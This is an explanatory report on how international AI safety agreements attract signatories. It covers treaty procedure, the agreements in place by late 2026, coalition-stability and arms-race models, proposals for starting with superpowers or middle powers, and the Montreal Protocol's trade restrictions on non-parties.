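# How international AI safety agreements gain signatories

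## What joining an agreement means, and which AI agreements exist

In an international AI safety agreement, governments, companies or both accept common rules meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Such harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over the systems. A few agreements are treaties, which create duties under international law, but most are declarations or voluntary pledges that create no such duties.

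An agreement of any form applies only to those who join it. A handful of companies in a few countries, the frontier developers, train the most capable models, and even one of them working outside the rules can endanger everyone who follows them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, list three reasons why researchers want more than national rules: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; harm from AI crosses borders; and states that compete with one another may neglect safety. But a state that stays out still enjoys much of the safety that others' efforts produce, which economists call free riding, so the states an agreement most needs may have good reason not to join.

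### From negotiation to entry into force

A treaty starts as a text that negotiators agree on. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, spent two years on its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on the subject. All 46 members, the EU and 11 outside states took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2024 the members' foreign ministers adopted the text, a step that fixes a treaty's wording but does not bind anyone to it.

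The next step is signature. A government that signs a large treaty usually indicates only that it approves of the text and intends to seek consent for it at home. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a signatory must not act so as to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it decides whether to join. This duty is limited. A state that had signed a treaty limiting the size of AI training runs would not yet have to observe the limit, though other signatories could fairly object if it helped a company move data centers beyond the reach of future inspectors. A government can also end the duty by making clear that it will not join. The United States did so in 2002 with the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000.

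A signatory ratifies a treaty when it accepts the treaty as binding, normally after some approval at home. Some governments call ratification "acceptance" or "approval". A state that never signed can usually join in one step, called accession. The EU signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, twenty months after the signing.

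To finish joining a treaty, a state that has approved it at home must also notify the depositary, the government or organization that keeps the treaty's records. China is the depositary for the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. When Russia's cabinet accepted that agreement, it told the foreign ministry to inform China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*.

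Even a state that has ratified a treaty may not be bound by it yet, because most large treaties have a minimum participation clause, which delays their entry into force until enough states have joined. The High Seas Treaty, which protects ocean life outside national waters, for example, opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and needed 60 ratifications. It reached them on 19 September 2025 and entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. By 23 September 2026 it had 100 parties, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The first 60 ratifications took two years, while the next 40 took about one. That fits the idea that states are more likely to join a treaty when others have joined, but it far from proves it. Many of the later parties must have begun their domestic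 procedures before the treaty reached 60 ratifications, and its approaching first conference gave them a reason to hurry.

The Council of Europe convention, the first binding treaty on AI, has a far lower threshold for taking effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organization's member states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, more than two years after the convention opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only the EU's ratification, so the convention was not yet in force.

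### Treaties, declarations and pledges

A text is a treaty if the states that agree to it intend to create duties under international law, whatever its title. If a party breaks such a duty, the others may demand that it stop, and in serious cases they may suspend their own obligations toward it.

A political declaration carries no such consequences. A government that ignores one loses some standing and perhaps some goodwill. A minister can sign a declaration quickly, without a vote in parliament, but the next minister can abandon it just as quickly. Signing can still bring benefits. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon, are only a political commitment, yet NASA (2026) counts 75 signatories, up from eight founders in 2020, and tells newcomers that signing can lead to working with it on lunar exploration.

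Companies cannot become parties to a treaty of this kind. Its rules reach them through national law, and governments may keep considerable choice in how this happens. Norway declared that it would apply the Council of Europe convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

A company pledge is a firm's own promise, and publicity is the main thing holding the firm to it. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six technology companies signed in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable,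 but its text allows for governments to write the measures into law later.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code is tied to a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The code gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and have to find another way to show it.

### Consent, and four ways to win it

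Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, even if most other states have. In 2023, for example, the neighbors Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana were bound by different versions of the same trade agreement on intellectual property because only Côte d'Ivoire had accepted an amendment (Trade β Blog, *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?*, 2023).

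International law can sometimes bind states without their consent, but this offers little help with AI. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal duty, and it can bind states that never signed anything, but no custom has formed around the training of frontier models. The UN Security Council can issue orders to all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto them. Anyone who wants a reluctant state to join an AI agreement therefore has to persuade, pay or pressure it.

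Parties to an agreement can gain new signatories in four ways. They can tie *market access* to membership by trading with outsiders on worse terms or not at all. They can offer *member benefits*, such as computing power or technical aid, that outsiders do not get. They can rely on *demonstration effects*, where the experience of earlier members or a visible event changes what outsiders believe about the costs and risks. Or they can apply *reputational pressure*. Growth in membership affects each of these differently.

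Of the incentives to join, market access strengthens the most as membership grows. If every member state bars a non-member's exports of some product, the loss is tolerable when members buy a tenth of those exports but may be ruinous when they buy four fifths. A small group that restricts trade can easily hurt itself more than its target. Advanced chips may be an exception, because so few firms make them that a small group with the right suppliers could have leverage from the start.

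How the value of membership changes as an agreement grows depends on what members share. A $10 billion computing fund is worth $1 billion each to ten members but only $200 million each to fifty. Shared warnings about dangerous model behavior become more valuable as states join, because each new member may have information the others lack. Growth also makes free riding more tempting. An outsider becomes safer as more states restrain themselves, even if it does not restrain itself, so the benefits reserved for members have to outweigh the increasing safety it gets without joining.

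The first few members of an agreement influence hesitant governments most, because their experience shows whether the rules are bearable. The thirtieth member teaches a hesitant government little unless the two are similar in wealth, politics or industry. Bad early experiences spread as readily as good ones. Reputational pressure grows as more governments join, since there is no shame in staying out while most others do, but a lone holdout is conspicuous. That pressure fades if the sponsors attracted members by weakening the text, or if the holdouts can join a rival group. These claims are inferred from governments' incentives, and no binding agreement on AI safety has yet grown large enough to test them.

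### The agreements as of December 2026

The counts below are of signatories, which for the treaties are not the same as parties. Where a count may have changed, a date in brackets shows when it applied.

| Agreement | Type | Main subject | Signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Declaration | Frontier AI safety | 28 states and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Declaration | Safety, innovation, inclusion | 27 states and the EU | China |
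| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Company pledge | Frontier AI safety | 16 at launch, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Council of Europe convention, Sept 2024 | Treaty, not in force | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | 20 states and the EU (Oct 2026) | China, India, Russia |
| Paris summit statement, Feb 2025 | Declaration | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom |
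| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary code tied to binding law | Safety, transparency, copyright | About 26, plus xAI for the safety chapter only (Aug 2025) | Meta |
| Pax Silica, Dec 2025 | Declaration | Supply chains | 24 (June 2026) | China |
| New Delhi summit declaration, Feb 2026 | Declaration | Access and development | 86 states and 2 organizations at release | No leading AI state |
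| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Treaty | Development and cooperation | 38 (Nov 2026) | United States, EU states, India |
| White House Accord, Sept 2026 | Company pledge | Frontier AI safety | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon |

The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul company commitments, the White House Accord and one chapter of the EU code are mainly about safety, but none of these agreements is a treaty. The two treaties in the table are mainly about other subjects.

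The Council of Europe convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI. Some states that helped to write it have not signed it. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* names the 11 non-member states that took part in the drafting. Of these, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not.

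The World AI Cooperation Organization began with 29 signatories on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. None was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said that the organization had 38 founding members, that China was the first to ratify, and that the organization's focus was practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*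 (2026).

It is less clear whether that agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may confuse the two.

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported 22 signatories in June 2026, while Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, gave 24 in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026). Helberg's figure is the more direct because he runs the effort. Separately, 35 countries backed a statement on "AI opportunity", but that number is not a count of Pax Silica's members. In The National's *US expands Pax Silica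 consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Helberg described the statement as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

In November ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The declaration's security provisions address theft, smuggling and dependence on unreliable suppliers, but do not limit what the signatories' own companies may build.

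No agreement in the table caps frontier development. A cap would probably look like the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, most of which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. The proposed thresholds for regulation vary ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues favor a threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause. They found in 2025 that existing initiatives relied largely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and the newer entries in the table are consistent with that finding.

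Neither treaty includes both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Both governments have signed the declarations made at Bletchley and New Delhi. In September 2026, their senior officials discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. VOA (2026) reported that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November.

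## Deciding who must join first, and how a small group grows

An agreement that starts with only a few states can still matter if others join later. Economists who study environmental treaties have found reasons to expect that other states won't join, at least when the rules are costly to follow.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that hold because their members form a stable coalition, in which no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). Economists first used these conditions to study price-fixing cartels (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*). In the usual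 model, states first decide whether to join. The members then choose the policy that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

In an example with ten equal states, each state that restrains its AI development gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1, but loses 2.5 by doing so. No state will do this alone, since it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. Two states acting together would each gain 2 and lose 2.5, so they won't do it either. Three would each gain 3 and lose 2.5, so three is the smallest group whose members come out ahead.

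| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | (none) | 75 |

A group of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two no longer benefit from restraint and abandon it, so the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to zero. A fourth state would get 1.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it stays out, and if the sponsors persuaded it to join, it would soon leave. If all ten joined, each would get 7.5, but any one of them could then get 9 by leaving while the rest continued their restraint. The ten states therefore end up with a combined 22.5 out of a possible 75.

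Raising the cost of restraint from 2.5 to 6.5 increases the stable coalition to seven members, because seven is the smallest number that gains anything. But full cooperation would now bring each state only 3.5. In this model, large coalitions form only when there is little to gain from them. Barrett concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the early models typically produced coalitions of two or three countries, and a later one with a common choice of cost functions never produced more than four.

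The result also holds for vaccination, so it does not depend on pollution. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) applies the same conditions to a model of 15 identical countries linked by travel, where each country can save on vaccines if its neighbors vaccinate. The stable coalition again has three members.

Real treaties are much larger. Harstad puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries in the lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This is probably partly because many treaties require little of their members. Grabisch and colleagues report a model with unequal countries in which large coalitions formed only by including countries that contributed little to the common good. An AI declaration that attracts 80 or 90 signatories may likewise require little of them.

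Harstad has another explanation. Climate treaties usually limit emissions but let each state decide how much to invest in green technology. States invest little when a new round of bargaining is near, because the others will ask a state with plenty of clean energy to make deeper cuts. If a state that was expected to join stays out, the members sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to return, and they invest less in the meantime. This also hurts the absent state, so it has a reason to join from the start. The mechanism might carry over to AI if members have to invest in something that also benefits outsiders, such as safety research, but nobody has tried it there.

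### What can make a coalition grow

The example changes if outsiders lose more as membership grows. Suppose each member trades less with outsiders, so that an outsider loses 0.4 for every member, while members lose nothing (to keep the sums simple). With three members, a fourth state still prefers to stay out, because it gets 1.8 outside and 1.5 inside. With four members, a fifth state gets 2.4 outside and 2.5 inside, so it joins, and the advantage of joining increases with each new member until all ten states are in. The tipping point is therefore between three and four members, and a coalition below it doesn't grow by itself.

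The sponsors therefore only have to get past the one step where a state would lose by joining alone, not persuade seven reluctant states. The easiest way is to bring in two states at once. If a fourth and a fifth state sign together, each gets 2.5, up from 1.8 outside. Negotiators who know roughly where the tipping point lies can look for pairs or small groups of states that would each refuse to go first but would sign together.

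If a minimum participation clause keeps the agreement from taking effect until all ten states have joined, a state that refuses can no longer benefit from the restraint of the other nine. It gets 7.5 if it joins and nothing if it refuses. With a threshold of seven, each of the seven members gets 4.5 and would lose all of it by leaving, but the three outsiders still get 7 each without restraining themselves.

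Nobody joining is also a stable outcome, because a state has no reason to sign if it expects the agreement to fall short of its threshold. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* shows this in a general model, where players each decide whether to take part in a project that succeeds only with enough participants. When the project needs everyone, the two stable outcomes are that all take part or none do. When the threshold is lower and taking part requires a large contribution, the only stable outcome is that none do. If the required contribution is small, a group can settle either at zero or at some share of participants. Which outcome the group reaches depends on how many were willing at the start. For a similar reason, Harstad suggests that likely participants might announce a target size for their coalition, since this could lead everyone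 to expect the larger of several possible outcomes.

States also have to believe that the others will keep to the clause. Suppose nine of the ten states have signed and the tenth refuses. The nine would get 6.5 each if they went ahead without it, and nothing if they waited for the tenth, as the clause requires. The tenth state can guess that they will go ahead. Sponsors can try to prevent this by naming the states that must join, but then any one of those states can hold up everyone else. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, requires only five ratifications, so few that hardly any state could feel that the outcome depends on it.

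A threshold can count things other than states. *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), sets out a threshold for a planned advisory center that requires both a number of ratifications and a total amount of money owed by the parties. An AI agreement could count computing capacity in the same way, so that fifty states without a frontier developer could not bring it into force.

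*An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration* describes an experiment with 191 participants, in sessions of about 30 to 35. Each participant played six versions of a game in which a group project needed at least two, four or five contributors. In half of the versions, players had to take part in the group game, and in the other half they could choose an individual option instead. Before deciding, they estimated what the others would do, and the experimenters rewarded good estimates. Having the individual option made players more optimistic about the others and made collaboration easier, possibly because people who choose to join when they could have opted out are more likely to contribute. If the same holds for governments, sponsors should not be too quick to press unwilling states into a founding group. But the experiment is weak evidence on treaties because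 it studied individuals and small projects. Participants also played each version only once and learned no results until the end, while diplomats watch each other for years.

States can also make their restraint conditional, through what economists call matching commitments. Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, studied two countries that each declare a matching factor and then decide how much to cut. A country's total cut is

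A₁ = a₁ + m₁a₂

where a₁ is the cut it makes in any case, a₂ is the other country's unconditional cut, and m₁ is the factor by which it matches that cut. If m₁ is 0.5, every 10 units that country 2 cuts bring another 5 from country 1. Each country therefore gets more for its own effort than it would alone. Molina and colleagues proved that both countries end up with lower emissions and are better off than without the agreement. They need no central authority, but they do have to keep their promises.

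The proof covers only two countries, and the case of many countries was still unsolved in 2020. This limit matters less for AI than for the climate, since two countries lead AI development. A bigger difficulty is that it is less clear what one unit of restraint in AI would be, whereas a country can cut emissions in small steps that others can measure. Molina and colleagues also assume that each country is indifferent to how well the other does, which poorly describes the United States and China.

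A penalty for leaving can also keep a larger group stable, as Grabisch and colleagues found in their own model. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves any group larger than three gains exactly 1.5, so a penalty slightly above 1.5 would hold any such group together. The penalty would not make anyone join, however, and a state unsure about the agreement may stay out because it could not easily leave.

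### Whether AI fits the model

AI safety has some features of a public good, which everyone can use without leaving less for others, so it invites free riding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues write in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a few states may still have enough resources and enough at stake to provide the good whatever others do. Economists call such states a privileged group. For example, the United States might enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and others would benefit.

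The ten-state example, however, assumes that each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety, which is doubtful for the most extreme risks. If one uncontrolled system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, restraint by nine capable states is worth little when the tenth goes ahead. Safety of this kind is closer to a project with a threshold, where every state able to build such a system must take part. It therefore makes sense to separate the few states that could build one from the many that could not. Only the many can free ride, because any one of the few could undo the others' restraint by going ahead.

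Rival powers have a different reason to stay out, which is that they might win. Aarne and Petrie (2025) address this in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposal to add a secure processor to AI chips that could prove to outsiders what a chip had been used for. An appendix gives a simple calculation of when two rival powers would enter an agreement that relied on such chips, and when they would keep it.

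They set the value of the agreement at 1 for each side. Outside it there is a race, which may end in catastrophe, worth 0 to both. If it doesn't, one side wins and the other loses, and they count losing as 0 as well. A state then prefers the agreement if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

In one example, the value of winning is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state keeps the agreement as long as its chance of winning by breaking it is below 74%. If the others can detect cheating quickly, a cheater gets only a small head start, and its chance of winning should stay below that level.

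Joining an agreement is harder than staying in one, because one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that, given plausible values, joining may still be in the interest of a leader with an 80% chance of winning. But with the values in their own example, this leader would do slightly better by racing. If joining is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. The leader would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. That threshold rises to 37.5% if winning is worth 2, and to about 58% if winning is worth 3.

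With a 20% chance of winning, the state that is behind expects only 0.27 from the race, compared with 1 from the agreement. It could give up a good deal and still be better off, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could offer the leader concessions. In their example, the leader needs only a little more than 0.08 on top of its share to join. A treaty that treats both sides equally may therefore fail where one that slightly favors the leader would succeed.

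These numbers are illustrative. Aarne and Petrie based the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, half of whom gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also admit that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. Counting the two as equally bad makes racing look less attractive than it is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes to a different view of the leader. It models two states that can either pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can harm a state more than victory would benefit it, a possibility that Aarne and Petrie's model does not allow. Both states pause if they perceive the harm as very high, and both race if they perceive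 it as low, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, under some conditions each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and under others the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large lead makes restraint easier, while for Aarne and Petrie it makes joining an agreement less attractive. A state that pauses in the model slows down but keeps its advantage, so it can still win. The agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe roughly preserves the balance of power and gives both sides the same value. A leader might therefore accept a pause that preserves its lead but reject an agreement that shares the gains equally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that each side's incentives may depend sensitively on this gap.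 However, it is hard to estimate the chance of winning from a seven-month lead, and the two governments may well reach different estimates.

### The case for refusing, and the reply

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the United States, as the leading state, should refuse such agreements altogether. McBride and Thierer write that authoritarian states would sign and cheat, using the time to catch up or overtake. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to give. Nuclear treaties could rely on scarce materials that inspectors could track, whereas the cost of training advanced AI is falling. Nuclear treaties also had a clear goal, while states do not agree on what "safe" AI means.

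McBride and Thierer also think that warnings about catastrophe are exaggerated, and much of their conclusion depends on this. If the chance of catastrophe is zero, the leader in Aarne and Petrie's example expects 1.2 from racing and should stay out of the agreement. Their point about cheating holds whether or not the warnings are exaggerated. If a cheater can work unseen for a year, its chance of winning rises, and even a state that fears catastrophe has reason not to trust the agreement.

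*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because it raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the technology. It calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which a state would rather stop if its rival stopped, and races only because it cannot be certain that its rival has. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would gain by racing even with that certainty.

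If they are right, good verification could be enough to bring both powers in. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone will fail, and someone must add rewards or penalties. Which is true depends on what each government believes about the danger, and governments that see little danger will not find this reply convincing.

### The states an agreement cannot do without

A state is indispensable if the agreement would fail without it even when every other state has joined. The United States and China are both indispensable, since either could continue frontier development alone. A few other states matter because of what their companies make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, lists the main bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the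 chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need.

The Netherlands could undermine an agreement without training a frontier model if it stayed out and sold chipmaking machines to another outsider. A country with a large stock of advanced chips could similarly rent them out. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market, so a full list of states with some leverage would be longer. But few of them could stop frontier development alone.

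The list will also change. China is trying to replace each of the foreign suppliers, though MIRI describes its progress as slow. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system requires. An agreement that depends on these bottlenecks will therefore be easier to enforce in its first years than later, unless new suppliers have joined by then.

### Starting with everyone

The most familiar way to start is to invite every state, but if the forum decides by consensus, a single country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes this problem in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. *UN*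 names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have repeatedly blocked talks on a binding treaty.

Support elsewhere has been broad. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In autumn 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

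The 128 parties to the convention met in Geneva that November. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules. Russian objections to the procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, and the delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. The expert group may recommend a binding protocol, but the parties would again have to adopt it by consensus.

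Thirteen years of talks have thus led only to a mandate for two more years of talks. This is partly because of the consensus rule, but also because most of the states that vote for rules on autonomous weapons would give up little by accepting them, and those that would give up the most object. Supporters could leave the forum and write their own treaty, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. The landmine ban came quickly, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A frontier AI agreement would face the same division in a universal forum, and even fewer states would have much to give up. Such a forum is therefore a poor place to begin, though it may be useful later to give an existing agreement wider legitimacy.

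### Starting with the few that matter most

The alternative is to begin with the indispensable states. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one international laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The United States and China might champion it, with an initial coalition around them. They wanted an early and credible promise that every other country could join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI's team, makes the United States and China the first members of a governing council, which could later admit other states with power over AI development. The draft keeps the council small so that the parties can respond quickly.

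Some economic work on climate treaties supports starting with a small group. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues for limiting negotiations to the twenty or so largest emitters. It concludes that emissions would fall even if the talks produced two or three competing treaties.

A small founding group also makes it easier for other states to join later. MIRI expects monitoring to cost the most early on, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work. This could be enough to keep a small country out. If the major economies set up the monitoring first, later members take on less of it. Under MIRI's agreement, a state that wants to leave would have 12 months in which it must help neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets that could be used to build superintelligence. This requirement is a heavy exit cost, similar to the one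 in Grabisch and colleagues' model.

This approach cannot start until two rivals agree, and talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with much smaller steps. Other countries may also resent rules that two powers wrote for them. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between the states that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use it can leave a few decision-makers in control of cooperation.

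### Starting with middle powers

A 2025 proposal would start an agreement without either superpower. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a summary of a paper from the organizations Conjecture and ControlAI, describes a binding agreement among countries that cannot win the race to superintelligence themselves. It argues that without such an agreement, these countries' best option is to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects their sovereignty.

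The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Before that point, members could show they were willing without provoking anyone or giving up much. The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people. So the founders would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

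From then on, the proposal relies on a tipping point. Members restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. As an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, they jointly raise the penalties, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defense. Each new member makes staying out more damaging. Eventually one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and since both know this, each has a reason not to be the last one outside. The hope is that the superpowers then switch from racing to cooperation and accept full verification.

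Critics doubt that the coalition would hold together long enough. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the paper honest about what would be necessary, but describes the plan as having "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". The coalition's members would have very different politics, and Leicht argues that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. The superpowers could also pressure members one at a time. A country that received an attractive private offer from Washington or Beijing would, like the fourth state in the ten-state example, be better off outside while the others carried the burden.

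The middle powers are exposed as well. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites a June 2026 American export-control directive that required Anthropic, a US frontier developer, to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the controls ended. American rules also apply to some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with US technology. The members with the most leverage, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, could thus expect rapid retaliation. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

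The proposal's main concern is timing. It predicts that economic pressure will work only while the superpowers are unsure that superintelligence is within reach. Aarne and Petrie's formula illustrates why. If winning is worth 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, and a trade loss of a little more than 0.08 would make joining the better choice. If the leader comes to believe that winning is worth 3, it expects 2.16 from racing, and the coalition would have to take away more than half of that.

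## Restricting trade with countries that stay out

The middle powers' plan relies on trade restrictions that tighten until outsiders join. No AI agreement yet obliges its members to restrict trade in this way. Some older treaties do, but usually only for the goods they regulate. Shepherd (2014) finds such rules in the treaties on endangered species, hazardous waste and the ozone layer (*Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*). The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is the best documented, and every UN member now belongs to it.

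The Montreal Protocol covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and related chemicals such as the halons in fire extinguishers. These gases drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes. A country that kept using them would benefit from the protection that others paid for, and it might also attract the factories that others were closing.

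### What the ozone treaty bars

The Montreal Protocol's rules on trade with countries outside it are in Article 4. The table combines dates from the UN Environment Programme's current text of *Article 4* with dates from *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a history by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

| Goods | Ban on imports from non-parties | Ban on exports to non-parties |
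|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |
| Products containing the main CFCs or halons | Due by May 1993 | None |
| Products made with CFCs but not containing them | Considered, never adopted | None |

The ban on products containing CFCs covered refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards. The parties also considered banning products made using CFCs, which would have covered many more goods because manufacturers used the chemicals to clean circuit boards and freeze food. They dropped the idea after an expert panel advised in 1993 that traces of CFCs in such goods were very expensive or impossible to detect.

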